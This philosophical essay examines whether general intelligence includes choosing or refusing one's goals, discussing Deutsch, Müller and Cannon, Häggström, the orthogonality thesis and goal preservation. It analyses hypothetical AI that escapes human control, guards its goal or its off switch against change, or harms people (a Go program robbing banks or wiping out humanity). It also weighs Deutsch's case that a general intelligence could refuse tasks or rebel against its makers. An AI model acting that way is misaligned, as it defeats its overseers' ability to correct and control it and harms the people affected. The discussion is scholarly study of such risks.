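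In 2006, Friedman and colleagues tested whether updating, inhibition and shifting predicted fluid intelligence, which is used to solve unfamiliar problems, and crystallised intelligence, which consists of acquired knowledge and skills. According to *Intelligence, creativity, and cognitive control*, only updating significantly predicted both. This fits a larger body of research on working memory, including a meta-analysis that found an average correlation of 0.48 between working memory and intelligence.

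*A cognitive neurogenetic approach to uncovering the structure of executive functions* gives figures from a different way of dividing these abilities. It separates a common component, which contributes to all the executive tasks, from components specific to updating and to shifting. It reports correlations with intelligence for 924 people aged 17 to 31, who took Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test made up of visual patterns to complete. It also cites results from Friedman and colleagues:

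| Component | Correlation among the 924 people | Correlation found by Friedman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Common to all executive functions | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| Specific to updating | 0.14 | 0.49 |
| Specific to shifting | −0.07 | −0.24 |

The negative figures for shifting apply only to the shifting-specific component, which is what remains of switching ability after removing what it shares with other executive functions. The shared part correlates positively with intelligence, so the figures do not mean that people who switch tasks well are less intelligent overall. The figure of −0.07 is also tiny, accounting for only about half a per cent of the variation in test scores. A negative relationship might arise because people who hold a goal firmly in mind do better on long problems but find it harder to let the goal go.

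*Investigating the Relation of Intelligence and Executive Functions in Children and Adolescents* notes that correlations between executive functions and intelligence vary between studies, and that most tests of a single executive function also draw on other abilities.

Even consistent results would not settle whether intelligence requires the ability to change tasks. The studies compare how well ordinary volunteers switch, and all of them can switch to some extent. A weak correlation among them doesn't show how intelligent someone would be if they could not switch at all. In a typical laboratory task, people also switch rules only when instructed, for example from sorting shapes by colour to sorting them by size. This does not measure whether they would ever decide for themselves that the task was not worth doing.

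### When a fixed goal counts as a deficit

A few accounts of intelligence include something like choosing one's goals. Goertzel (2023), in *Generative AI vs. AGI*, describes "open-ended intelligence", an idea he takes from Weaver. It is roughly a system's ability to keep existing as a distinct individual while changing beyond what it currently is, in unpredictable situations and with limited resources. On this view, goals develop along with the system and its surroundings. Goertzel contrasts this with most AI research on agents that learn from experience, which separates the goal from the system that pursues it. He suggests that even a version of AIXI with finite but enormous resources could be poor at this sort of self-transformation.

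Goertzel presents this as one of five ways to think about general intelligence. The others include doing most of the jobs people are paid to do, and adapting to an environment with limited resources, neither of which requires a system to pick its own goals. He also reports fairly broad agreement among AI researchers that general intelligence involves achieving a variety of goals in a variety of environments. He adds that narrow systems usually need some human reprogramming when their required behaviour changes, while people can adapt to new goals on their own. That is a reason to value flexibility about goals, but adapting to a new goal is a smaller achievement than choosing one.

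*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) rates an agent's generality separately from the complexity of the goals it can handle, each on a scale from 0 to 5. An agent reaches the top of the goal-complexity scale only if it can generate its own goals without a fixed limit. AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, got 1 for generality and 2 for goal complexity. A Waymo self-driving car got 2 and 4, and the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, equipped with tools, got 3 and 4. The car can do far fewer kinds of task than the language model, but it has to balance safety, speed and comfort as traffic changes.

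Kasirzadeh and Gabriel based these ratings on their own judgement, and they don't entirely separate the two scales. In discussing generality, they write that more general agents can set their own objectives across domains, but their definition of the highest level of generality requires only that an agent can perform the full range of human cognitive tasks.

The definitions agree about the chess engine but not about a more capable system with a fixed final goal:

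| Definition | An engine that can only play chess | A system that can do almost any task but has one fixed final goal |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter's measure | Very low score | Can have the highest score, as AIXI does |
| Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency | Its chess skill is not evidence of intelligence | Intelligent if it learns new skills efficiently |
| Generality across levels of difficulty | Low if the test includes tasks other than chess | High if it reliably solves the easier tasks of every kind |
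| Open-ended intelligence | Deficient | Deficient if the goal cannot change as the system develops |

Whether a confined system is less intelligent also depends on whether an outside barrier counts as part of the system. A capable language model behind a filter that blocks everything except questions about bank accounts would do badly on a broad test, though the filter removes none of the model's abilities.

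Most definitions of intelligence support Deutsch's view that the chess engine is less than generally intelligent, but because it can do so little, not because it never chose its goal. To show that a broadly capable system with a fixed goal also lacks intelligence, he would need either a definition that includes choosing goals or an argument that a system unable to choose them will be worse at something else.

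## Whether general intelligence includes the power to decline a task

People linked intelligence with freedom from any single task long before there were computers. In *Discourse on the method*, the seventeenth-century philosopher René Descartes proposed two tests for telling a human being from a machine that looked and moved like one. First, the machine might cry out when touched, but it could never arrange words to answer whatever people said to it. Second, it might match or surpass people at many things, but it would fail at others. Descartes called reason a "universal instrument" because it is useful on every occasion. He thought a machine needs a particular arrangement of parts for each action, and that no machine could in practice contain enough arrangements to cope with everything in life. Some animals are more skilful than people at certain things but hopeless at many others, and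 Descartes thought their skill no more proved that they had minds than a clock's accuracy proves that it has one.

A chess engine fails the second test, as Descartes would have expected. But both tests concern the range of things a machine can do, and a machine that could do anything its owner asked would pass them without ever declining a request. Descartes was wrong to think that each action needs its own parts. The same computer can run a chess program and a language model, and language models now give sensible answers on almost any subject. Deutsch similarly argues that any computer with a universal set of basic operations can imitate any other. In his view, a chess engine differs from a general intelligence in its program.

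The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter came closer to the idea of refusal in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), where he wrote that intelligence can jump out of the task it is performing and look at what it has done. This could mean stepping out of the procedure or out of the task itself. Someone adding up the numbers from 1 to 100 may notice after a while that 1 + 100, 2 + 99 and 3 + 98 all make 101, so the answer is 50 × 101 = 5,050. They have stepped out of the procedure but are still doing the sum. If they decide the sum is pointless and go for a walk, they have stepped out of the task. It is easy to see why intelligence would include the first ability, since it helps with whatever one is trying to do, but including the second needs a separate argument.

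### The digger wasp

Hofstadter's favourite example of behaviour without this ability was the digger wasp *Sphex*. In the usual story, the wasp drags a paralysed cricket to the entrance of her burrow, goes inside to inspect it, comes out and pulls the cricket in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches away during the inspection, she drags it back and inspects the burrow again. One wasp supposedly did this forty times. Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for such mechanical behaviour and considered it the opposite of how people see themselves.

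The philosopher Fred Keijzer traced the anecdote to its source in *The Sphex story* (2013) and found that the evidence had been mixed from the start. The French naturalist Henri Fabre reported in 1879 that one wasp repeated the routine forty times, and that others in her colony were just as stubborn. But in a second colony, wasps began to drag the cricket straight in, the first after two or three trials. The next day, in another place, Fabre fooled the wasp every time. Two later naturalists, the Peckhams, found that an American *Sphex* also gave up the inspection after several trials. A popular science book of 1931 reported both Fabre's forty repetitions and the Peckhams' result. The engineer Dean Wooldridge, who seems to have taken the story from that book, left out the Peckhams' result when he retold it in 1963, and Hofstadter and the philosopher Daniel Dennett passed on his version.

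So the story is poor evidence that insects are rigid. But even the more adaptable wasps did not decline their task. They dropped one step and kept stocking the burrow, like the person who finds a quicker way to do the sum.

### Deutsch's argument

Deutsch gives an explicit argument that a general intelligence could refuse. He follows the philosopher Karl Popper in holding that people create knowledge by guessing at explanations and criticising their guesses. His argument can be set out as follows:

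1. Chess programs improved because their designers confined the programs' attention ever more narrowly to moves likely to reach a fixed goal.
2. Creating explanations is a search with no objective fixed in advance. Objectives are themselves ideas, which the searcher invents and improves along the way.
3. A general intelligence is a system that can create explanations.
4. A general intelligence must therefore be able to revise its objectives, and no idea can be off limits to it.
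5. It could therefore decide not to win at chess, or not to play.

Deutsch imagines a generally intelligent system giving up a win to pursue a more interesting line of play, or inventing a new game. It might also refuse to show that it can play. If someone threatened to punish it, it might comply or rebel.

The definition of general intelligence is partly a choice of words, so someone who prefers Legg and Hutter's definition can reject it without disputing any facts. The claims about chess programs and objectives are more substantial.

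Deutsch attributes every improvement in chess programs since Alan Turing's first design in 1948 to narrowing, but faster computers also helped by letting programs examine more positions. More importantly, he conflates two kinds of narrowness. A program that stops examining hopeless sacrifices has narrowed its search within chess. It also cannot consider going for a walk, but nobody removed that option to make it play better. Turing's design already dealt only with chess, so the inability to leave the game was complete before the improvements began. Deutsch's claim that the engine's disability "is the very means by which it plays chess" is therefore true at most of the narrowing within chess. A general intelligence might benefit from such narrowing too, as long as it could widen its attention again.

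Chess programs therefore show that a system can play superb chess without goal flexibility, but not that a general intelligence needs it, so the argument depends on what Deutsch says about knowledge.

### Whether an inquiry can serve a fixed end

Deutsch takes from Popper the view that explanations have no criterion of truth. If so, nobody can write a test in advance that will pick out the right explanation, or train a program to find explanations by rewarding it for passing such a test. A trainer could reward accurate predictions without knowing which theory would produce them, but Deutsch would answer that a system can predict well without understanding why its predictions come true.

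Even if Deutsch is right, this mainly supports flexibility about instrumental goals. A medical researcher who wants to cure a disease might start by looking for a bacterium, come to suspect the immune system, and eventually decide that "the disease" is really two diseases. She could not have listed these changing objectives at the beginning, but each change served the same end. Bostrom's paperclip maker would need similar freedom when it studied metals. Deutsch needs the further premise that a system free to revise its instrumental goals must also be able to revise its final goal.

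One of Deutsch's own examples suggests otherwise. In *David Deutsch*, a podcast interview by Dwarkesh Patel, he says that only a general intelligence could have come up with the idea that a smartphone would be good to have. But an entrepreneur may come up with that new idea while pursuing the same goal throughout, such as making money.

Deutsch could support the missing premise by pointing out that nobody knows in advance which ideas a problem will require, so any idea a designer puts off limits might be the one needed. This is a good reason to let a system think about anything, including giving up its goal. But a system can understand an idea and still reject it, as Häggström's Go program does with the claim about keeping promises. Deutsch adds that the criteria a general intelligence uses to choose its ideas must be its own, and so presumably open to revision as well, but this assumes what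 he needed to show about final goals.

Deutsch also argues that forcing someone's creativity into a "monomaniacal channel" makes that person worse at overcoming unforeseen difficulties, and he cites prehistory as evidence. In his view, prehistoric people had the capacity to innovate for hundreds of thousands of years but made almost no progress, because their cultures trained children to be unable to depart from tradition. This argument relies heavily on inference about how people without written records raised their children. And by his own account, those cultures suppressed new methods as well as new goals. A group that punishes anyone who tries a new way of making an axe will stagnate even if its members are free to choose their final goals. Testing whether fixed goals do damage by themselves would require comparing people or systems that are equally free to try new methods but not equally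 free to choose their goals.

A fixed goal can get in the way of a discovery, especially if the goal is narrow. Suppose a chemist looking for a strong glue makes a weak one that peels off cleanly. If she only wants a strong glue, she will throw the weak one away. If she wants her company to make a profit, she may realise that people would buy notes they can stick up and take down again. That goal is also fixed, but it is broad enough to give her a reason to pursue the discovery. Throwing away the weak glue is a mistake only to someone who wants something besides strong glue.

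### What a refusal shows

Declining a task would by itself be weak evidence of a system's intelligence. AlphaZero resigns when its winning chances fall below a threshold its designers chose, and a developer can instruct a chat model to refuse certain questions.

Deutsch would agree that leaving a task is not enough. In Patel's interview, he says that a wolf chasing a rabbit may abandon the chase to mate if it sees a wolf of the opposite sex. He says this takes no creativity, because the same program will lead the next wolf to do the same in the same circumstances. But in his essay, Deutsch allows that a general intelligence could be deterministic, in which case an exact copy of it would also do the same in the same circumstances. So he presumably means that wolves behave alike because they inherit the program in their genes, whereas a person may refuse because of an idea that nobody had before.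 If so, whether a refusal takes creativity depends on what produced it.

People can also refuse without changing their goals. Suppose a player values winning a game at 3 and helping a friend at 8. The friend calls in distress, so the player leaves the game. Her values didn't change, and a machine with a fixed goal and the same weights would have left too. Deutsch needs a case in which she reconsiders the values, perhaps by deciding that winning is worth nothing. An observer who sees only that she left the game cannot tell which of the two happened.

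A system that never refuses a task may still be able to refuse. Deutsch mentions an acquaintance who often says he would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn it, though nothing about his brain prevents him. Similarly, a general intelligence might be able to give up chess and never want to.

Deutsch's remarks about systems that lack this power are in some tension with each other. In his view, it would be just as wrong to try to build a general intelligence with no choice but to play chess as to bring up a child who was mentally unable to decide how to live. If such a system is possible, general intelligence does not require the power to stop. Deutsch may mean only that the attempt would be wrong. He compares the result to a slave or a victim of brainwashing and expects that some of these systems would eventually rebel, which suggests that he doubts the restriction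 would hold. But if it did not hold, the system would have the power to stop, and its designers would only have made that power harder to use.

### Testing for the ability

Deutsch is doubtful about tests for general intelligence. To illustrate why, he imagines a school that makes Disobedience a compulsory subject, with an exam and extra credit for pupils who don't turn up. A pupil who stays away to earn the credit is doing what the school wants. Similarly, a system that refuses because its trainers rewarded refusal has not disobeyed them.

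This is a problem for tests that reward refusal, but researchers could still look for refusals that nobody requested or rewarded, and investigate what caused them. The cause might be a fault in the program or a goal that training produced by accident.

Deutsch later discussed a different test with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, Altman asked about a future "GPT-8" that solved quantum gravity (the problem of reconciling gravity with quantum theory) and could explain why it had picked the problem and how it had solved it. Deutsch said this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence. He also said that we know people are general intelligences by telling their story, and that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations".

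A solution to quantum gravity would show extraordinary ability even if a user had assigned the problem. Altman's request for an explanation is meant to show that the model chose the problem itself, but a language model's training text contains many good reasons for working on quantum gravity, and the model could repeat one whether or not it had chosen the problem. Researchers would have to test whether the stated reason affected what the model worked on. If the reason was that quantum gravity is the most fundamental open problem in physics, they could give the model strong evidence that another problem is more fundamental and see whether it switched. Even a model that switched might be choosing problems to serve one fixed goal, such as impressing physicists.

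Deutsch's answer also makes it harder to see what would count against his theory. In the essay, he says that anyone who wants to create a general intelligence will have to stop defining testable objectives and training programs to meet them. If a program trained this way solved quantum gravity and convincingly explained its choice, he could admit he had been wrong about the training or say that the program had outgrown its objective. Unless he says beforehand how to tell these cases apart, almost any success could fit his view.

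### Goals and living things

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) reach a similar view from biology in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*. They start from the uses an object offers an organism. A screwdriver, for example, can also open a tin of paint or hold a door ajar. They argue that nobody can list all such uses in advance, so no algorithm can deal with them, and only organisms can take advantage of new ones. They conclude that current algorithmic methods cannot produce a truly general AI. They write that such a system would have to "identify and refine its goals autonomously" (quoted in Calderonio, 2025, *The Start Button Problem*).

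The step from "nobody can list the uses" to "no algorithm can deal with them" is doubtful. Nobody can list every possible English sentence either, but a short program can keep producing new ones indefinitely. Roli and colleagues might answer that such a program only recombines a fixed vocabulary, while a new use may depend on a property of the object that nobody thought to include. The question would then be whether programs can learn to recognise new properties, and experiments with learning systems would be better evidence on that than the impossibility of a list. In any case, a robot that learned to prop doors open with a screwdriver would be showing flexibility about means, and might still have the goal its designers gave it.

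A contributor to the online discussion *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World* disputes the claim that an AI system's actions do not arise from the history of its internal organisation. The contributor argues that a language model has such a history in the gigabytes of numbers it learned during training, and suspects that the phrase is just an obscure way of saying "memory". The argument is a good one if the phrase means only that.

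But Jaeger (2023), at least, appeals to more than memory, arguing in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* that living things can set their own goals because they manufacture themselves. An organism constantly builds and repairs the body that keeps it alive, so unlike a chess engine, it has something at stake. This may explain how a creature comes to have goals of its own, but it doesn't explain the power to decline them. The digger wasp also manufactures herself, but she did not choose to care about stocking a burrow, because evolution gave her that goal.

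In *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger*, a 2026 episode of the podcast Brain Inspired, Jaeger discussed judgement, the ability to tell which problem is relevant to solve, as a fundamental difference between organisms and AI. Choosing problems matters, but a fixed goal can guide the choice, as it does for the paperclip maker.

Calderonio argues that someone has to press a machine's start button and the machine cannot object, whereas a complex organism can receive a stimulus and choose whether to respond. This compares a machine that is not yet running with an organism that is already active. A person cannot object to an alarm clock until it has woken them, and a program, once started, can read a request and turn it down.

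Self-government may be a matter of degree, with no single dividing line. The philosopher Michael Wheeler treats it this way in *Autonomy*, building on three questions from the philosopher Margaret Boden. They ask how far experience has shaped the mechanisms that direct a system's behaviour, how far those mechanisms organised themselves without a designer imposing them, and how far the system can reflect on them and change them. AlphaZero does well on the first, because it learned chess by playing against itself, but it cannot reflect on its own mechanisms. Wheeler adds that a fully autonomous agent must be able to form its own life-plan and revise it as it learns more.

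Wheeler thinks a machine might manage some of this. He cites research by Niker and colleagues, who suggest that human brains take on new values through Bayesian inference, a way of adjusting the probabilities of hypotheses as evidence comes in. AI programs already use the same technique. In his essay, Deutsch objects to Bayesian accounts of learning, arguing that updating can adjust or choose between existing guesses but cannot produce new ones. That would seriously limit a program that only updated. A larger program could have one part propose new values and another assess them, though it would still need some standard for assessing them.

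Wheeler is describing autonomy, and autonomy and intelligence don't always occur together. Someone who draws up a new life plan every week may be very autonomous but unable to get anything done.

### Flexibility as confusion

Häggström suggests that people may change what they pursue because their goals are unclear, not because they are more intelligent than a machine with a definite goal. Someone who isn't sure whether they play chess to win, to relax or to see their friends may play hard one day and walk away from the board the next. If they became certain that they only wanted to win, they would stop walking away, but they would be no worse at predicting, planning or learning. Definite goals may still have drawbacks, but we cannot infer that people are more intelligent than chess engines merely because people abandon games and engines do not.

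Deutsch could answer that inquiries often begin with unclear goals. A nurse may feel that something is wrong with the way her hospital treats patients without being able to say what. Working out what is wrong and what would be better is part of creating the knowledge. A machine that began with a precise target, such as shorter waiting times, might meet it without finding the problem. Deutsch could add that if people's goals changed only through confusion, they would drift at random, but people often argue about their goals and keep the changes that survive criticism.

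Häggström could accept much of this and say that such people are finding out what they wanted all along. A player who gives up tournaments after realising that she only ever enjoyed the company has clarified her goal without necessarily replacing it. Deutsch cannot easily say this of every case, because he thinks people create their objectives and keep improving them. That raises the question of what makes a new objective an improvement. If people always judge by the same standard, that standard works much like a fixed final goal. If the standard can change too, someone may end up with aims that their earlier self would have hated, and it is less clear why the change counts as an improvement.

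Deutsch would probably say that the standards can change as well. On a view like Popper's, people can criticise any one of their standards while relying on the others, and may later criticise those too. They would always have some standard to judge by, though no single one would have to last.

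## Whether a system that can step outside its task would also question its goal

Müller and Cannon think that a machine able to step outside its task should also be able to question its goal. If they are right, this undermines a common argument that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. They set the argument out like this:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
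2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.
3. Superintelligent AI therefore threatens humanity's existence.

Superintelligence here means an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every domain of interest. The second premise is the orthogonality thesis without the qualifier "more or less".

Müller and Cannon accept both premises only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The first premise is about general intelligence, because writers such as Bostrom describe superintelligence as more of what humans have. The second is about instrumental intelligence, so the conclusion doesn't follow from the two together. Treating instrumental intelligence as one part of general intelligence doesn't help, because the orthogonality thesis would then hold only for that part, and a superintelligence's other abilities might still affect its goals.

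Müller and Cannon think the argument fails even if it uses one sense of "intelligence" throughout. If it is only about instrumental intelligence, it covers systems like today's chess and Go programs, which are superhuman at their games but threaten nobody because they cannot step outside the game. If it is about general intelligence, the system can step outside its task, but it should then also be able to reflect on a terrible goal and give it up.

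They do not conclude that AI is safe. They accept that a badly designed or badly used instrumental system could cause very serious damage and that they may have overlooked a sound version of the argument.

The first premise is stronger than the argument needs. Many people who worry about AI think only that a superintelligence might escape human control, and a realistic chance of escape is enough to create a risk. But the dilemma remains under this weaker premise, because Müller and Cannon doubt that a single system could be both general enough to escape control and unable to reconsider its goal.

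### The frame problem

Müller and Cannon describe getting beyond the board as a change of frame, meaning a change in which facts and actions a system treats as relevant. The term comes from the frame problem, which began as a difficulty in describing actions in logic. If a robot moves a cup, its program has to record the cup's new position, but also that the cup is still blue, the door is still shut, and so on without end. The more general problem is how to specify what is relevant in a given situation.

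The designers of a chess program decide in advance what is relevant, because they give the program information only about the game. Someone playing chess at home has to keep judging what is relevant. A smell of burning has no bearing on the position, but it can be a reason to stop playing, and the player recognizes this without having been told which smells matter.

Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out orders and stay alive, and that problem hardly changes. The general has to notice how events on the battlefield change what matters, and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. In their view, calling both problem solvers hides the difference between doing well within one frame and moving between frames.

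The example of the general who withdraws from a battle does not show that a system that can step outside its task would also question its goal, because the general's goal throughout is to win the war. A general who resigned because she thought the war was unjust would be questioning her final goal, but she would not need to be any better at strategy to do so. Like the general who withdraws, Omohundro's chess machine keeps its goal, and it starts to consider electricity supplies because they affect its chess.

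If Russell's coffee robot can realise that its off switch is relevant to its errand, Müller and Cannon see no reason why it would not also realise that reflecting on its goals is relevant. Any line between the two seems arbitrary to them.

A system could step outside its task without questioning its goal if it considered only what affects whether the goal is achieved. A robot fetching coffee would then investigate its off switch, because the switch affects whether the coffee arrives. It would ignore the question of whether coffee is worth fetching, because the answer usually doesn't affect delivery.

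A real system could not calculate how every fact affects its goal, so it would need a quicker way to pick the facts worth considering. If it learned this from people, who often treat moral questions as relevant, it might consider those questions too. Müller and Cannon would still need to show that considering moral questions would change what the system did.

### What a superhuman Go program could think

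To illustrate the supposedly arbitrary line, Müller and Cannon imagine "AlphaGo+++", a massively improved version of DeepMind's Go program. They list four thoughts that people who warn about AI suppose it could have, and ten that it supposedly could not. The table gives seven of the fourteen, with an assessment of whether each would help a program that cares only about winning at Go:

| Thought | Supposedly open to the program? | Would it help the program to win? |
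|---|---|---|
| I cannot win if I am turned off | Yes | Yes |
| I can win by robbing a bank and bribing my opponent | Yes | Yes |
| World domination would involve suppressing others, who may suffer | No | Yes, because people who suffer may resist |
| Stabbing the human hurts them, and should thus be avoided | No | The fact about pain might help, but the advice would not |
| Consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones | No | Yes, because inconsistent goals waste effort |
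| Winning by superior play is more honourable than winning by bribery | No | Only if its reputation affects later games |
| Some things are more important than winning at Go | No | No |

To plan world domination well, a program would have to foresee that people would suffer and fight back. A superintelligent program would therefore have some of the thoughts on the closed list. It could also understand the rest, given Häggström's distinction between being able to think about a claim and being able to accept it. But it might not treat suffering as a reason to change its plans.

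Müller and Cannon suppose that the orthogonality thesis requires a system that cannot consider changing its goal, while the thesis's defenders describe one that can consider it but has no motive to make the change. The thesis allows a system to consider any ethical claim and even to believe it. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, argues that a superintelligence might give the best answers to moral questions and write excellent ethics papers without caring about what is right. Müller and Cannon read the thesis as denying any relation between intelligence and the ability to reflect on goals. Dung takes it to deny only a relation between intelligence and the goals themselves, which is closer to Bostrom's wording.

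### Whether AIXI is a counterexample

AIXI, the ideal agent with the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure, seems to refute Müller and Cannon because it is competent in an enormous range of environments yet always pursues reward. But even AIXI-tl, a limited version that is computable in principle, would need far more computing power than anyone could ever supply.

Müller and Cannon point out that AIXI and similar systems cannot revise their reward functions. AIXI therefore never reflects on its goal, so it is not an example of a system that reflects on its goal and decides to keep it.

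That is correct, but a widely competent system with a harmful goal could be dangerous whether or not it can reflect on that goal. If AIXI is widely competent and cannot reflect, then wide competence does not guarantee reflection.

Müller and Cannon could make a weaker claim about likelihood instead, that the general systems people build may resemble human beings more than AIXI and may therefore reflect on their goals. AIXI does not refute this claim, because nobody can build it, but they would need evidence about how real systems develop to support it.

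### Four ways to keep a bad goal

Müller and Cannon consider four reasons why an intelligent system might go on pursuing a bad goal. It might be unable to reflect on its goals, be able to reflect but never do so, reflect without revising them, or revise them without acting on the revision. They reply that people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. This shows that a general intelligence can do these things, but not that every general intelligence will, since generally intelligent people have also spent decades trying to prove a theorem, reach enlightenment or exterminate their neighbours.

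Häggström answers each possibility in turn:

- Unable to reflect: he rejects this, because humans can reflect on their goals and a superintelligence would have all of our cognitive abilities.
- Able to reflect but never does: he thinks a superintelligence would sometimes reflect on its final goal, though it is unclear how often.
- Reflects but never revises: he thinks this is almost right, because revising a final goal would rarely serve that goal.
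- Revises but doesn't act: he rejects this, because an AI system's goal is by definition what it acts to achieve.

Häggström is uncertain only about how often a system would reflect on its final goals. A superintelligence would constantly reflect on its instrumental goals, because choosing them is a large part of planning. He suspects that how often it would reflect on its final goals depends on its design. People seem to find it useful to step back and look at their lives from outside, and they do this more than less intelligent animals, but he calls it wild extrapolation to infer that a superintelligence would do it even more. Reflection might also come too late, since a Go program could wipe out humanity to make room for more computers before it questioned whether Go mattered.

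Müller and Cannon also discuss a system that sees what is right but has no motive to do it, which philosophers traditionally call weakness of the will. They question whether such a system is possible, and whether a superintelligence without any motivation would be a threat. But a paperclip maker that ignored its moral insights would still be strongly motivated to make paperclips, and by Häggström's definition it would never have revised its goal.

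### The goal-preservation argument

Häggström's view that a system would rarely revise its final goal is based on an argument that he shares with Bostrom and Omohundro:

1. The agent judges every possible action by its current final goal.
2. Adopting a different final goal is one of those actions.
3. After adopting a different goal, the agent would stop working towards the old one, and so would usually achieve less of it.
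4. Judged by the current goal, adopting a different one is therefore usually worse than keeping it.
5. So the agent usually keeps its goal.

Suppose an AI that makes paperclips expects to produce a million of them if it keeps its current goal and a thousand if it switches to preserving ecosystems. It might know a great deal about what people value in forests and coral reefs, but it compares the two goals by how many paperclips each would produce, so it keeps its current goal. To prefer preserving ecosystems, it would need another standard for comparing goals, and at this stage it has none.

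The argument also assumes that the agent's goal concerns the future. An agent that cared only about the result of its next action would lose nothing by changing what it pursued afterwards.

The third step includes the word "usually" because a threat can give a system a reason to switch goals, as with Häggström's captured paperclip maximiser, which must choose between 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips and destruction.

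If the captor might be bluffing, the maximiser's choice depends on p, the probability that the threat is real. Suppose refusing would let it make 10<sup>18</sup> paperclips if the threat is a bluff, but none if the threat is real. Refusing then yields (1 − p) × 10<sup>18</sup> paperclips on average. Accepting yields 10<sup>17</sup> if the captor keeps its promise, so the maximiser should accept only if p is greater than 0.9.

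The maximiser's choice also depends on its theory of rational decision. Häggström notes that accepting makes sense under the two classical theories: causal decision theory, which evaluates an action by its effects, and evidential decision theory, which evaluates an action by what it is evidence for. Accepting seems not to make sense under functional decision theory, which is newer and controversial. Roughly, an agent following this theory asks what would happen if its way of deciding always gave a certain answer, including when someone else predicts that answer. The captor can read the maximiser's source code, and would have less reason to make a threat if the code showed that the maximiser would refuse any threat of this kind.

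The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a superintelligent paperclip maker couldn't rise above its narrow outlook and see that preserving ecosystems is a better goal. Häggström answered that a machine that did so must have had a different goal from the start, something like making paperclips until a worthier goal turned up.

This answer protects the argument, but it means that no observed change could disprove the claim that agents keep their final goals, because any apparent change can count as the discovery of a deeper goal. The claim also becomes less useful for prediction, because an engineer who had watched a system make paperclips for years could not tell whether making paperclips was its final goal. Häggström admits to "a bit of circularity", since his answer assumes that stable final goals are possible.

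### Whether abandoning a goal is irrational

A more recent objection is that rationality may not require an agent to keep its goals. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) distinguishes means-rationality (taking suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing one's ends for good reasons). The goal-preservation argument appeals only to means-rationality. But according to the paper, dropping a goal is not in itself a failure to take a required means to a goal the agent has.

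If someone training for a marathon stops wanting to run it, skipping training from then on is not a mistake. The paper calls this a timing problem.

The moment of change is harder to judge if she chooses the change. Suppose she still wants to run, and someone offers her a pill that would remove the desire. If she judges the pill only by its effect on her chances of finishing the race, she will refuse it. A program that calculates how many paperclips each action will produce would reject a change of goal for the same reason. Even if dropping a goal breaks no rule of rationality, the program's calculation still leads it to keep the goal. The objection is therefore more effective against the claim that rational agents must preserve their goals than against the prediction that systems designed to maximise something will do so.

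You would presumably refuse a pill that would make you enjoy killing. This gives some support to the idea that agents protect their goals, but the support is weaker if you refuse because you believe that killing is wrong. In an online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a co-author accepts that such a belief might give an agent a reason not to change its goals. The co-author adds that defenders of goal preservation cannot rely on this reason without assuming moral realism, the view that some moral claims are objectively true, and that the instrumental convergence thesis does not assume this.

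Sharadin (2024) questions a different part of the reasoning, arguing in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's case for instrumental convergence needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. He considers accounts based on probability and on fit, and concludes that accepting either weakens the case for alarm. This objection matters most for agents whose goals give no clear way to compare actions. A paperclip maker that calculates how many paperclips to expect from each action already has a rule for choosing, whether or not philosophers would call that promotion.

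### Totschnig's objection

In *Fully Autonomous AI*, the philosopher Totschnig (2020) calls the reasoning that an agent would preserve its final goal the "finality argument". He objects to the assumption that this goal is separate from the agent's understanding of the world. If the goal depends on that understanding, learning can change the goal without the agent deciding to give it up.

Learning can change what a goal means. Totschnig takes an example from the philosopher Steve Petersen, who asks whether something still counts as a paperclip if it looks like one but can never be used, because the machine that made it has consumed all the paper and people. A superintelligence that decided such an object isn't a paperclip would have a reason not to turn the whole universe into them.

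A designer might try to avoid this by specifying an alloy, a shape and a range of sizes. Totschnig replies that technical terms depend on theories too. The definition of a metre, for example, uses "light", "vacuum" and "second". If the underlying theory turned out to be confused, the agent would have to reinterpret the goal or abandon it. People today would face the same difficulty with an instruction from an earlier century to collect phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning released. They could conclude that the goal is impossible, or try to work out what its author would have wanted if they had known modern chemistry.

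Even if learning can change how a system interprets its goal, the change may not make the system safe. The paperclip maker, for example, might decide that paperclips require paper and people, and then keep billions of people in warehouses, clipping and unclipping documents. Totschnig accepts that the results could be highly unexpected, and says that no one can predict how a superhuman AI would come to understand the words of its goal. Some systems also have no verbal goal to interpret. During training, AlphaZero received a number for each win, draw or loss, and new ideas about what winning means would not have changed those numbers.

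Totschnig makes the more ambitious claim that learning can change whether an agent considers its goal valid. He expects a general intelligence to understand that a goal has authority only if some value or principle supports it, and so to adopt only goals that seem valid by the values it recognises. Philosophers disagree about whether values come from the objective world, reason, evolution or the subjective will, but Totschnig argues that on any of these views, an AI that found values in the relevant source would probably change its original goal.

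Understanding where a motive comes from does not remove it. A biologist who can explain why natural selection gave people a taste for sugar still enjoys cake. A paperclip maker could know that its designers chose its goal for no good reason and still go on making paperclips. Totschnig would have to show that recognising a goal as groundless always weakens its influence on behaviour.

Totschnig thinks his opponents imagine future AI on the model of existing machines, such as a self-driving car that can learn nothing outside road traffic. The contrast between existing machines and future AI was clearer in 2020 than it is now, when language models can discuss the nature of goals as readily as traffic. Segerdahl (2022), commenting on Totschnig's article, observes that the debate seems to be about projecting the right human self-image onto future AI, and asks whether that is a meaningful aim.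 His doubt is reasonable, since neither a car nor a person is obviously a good guide to a system nobody has built yet.

### Dennis's reply

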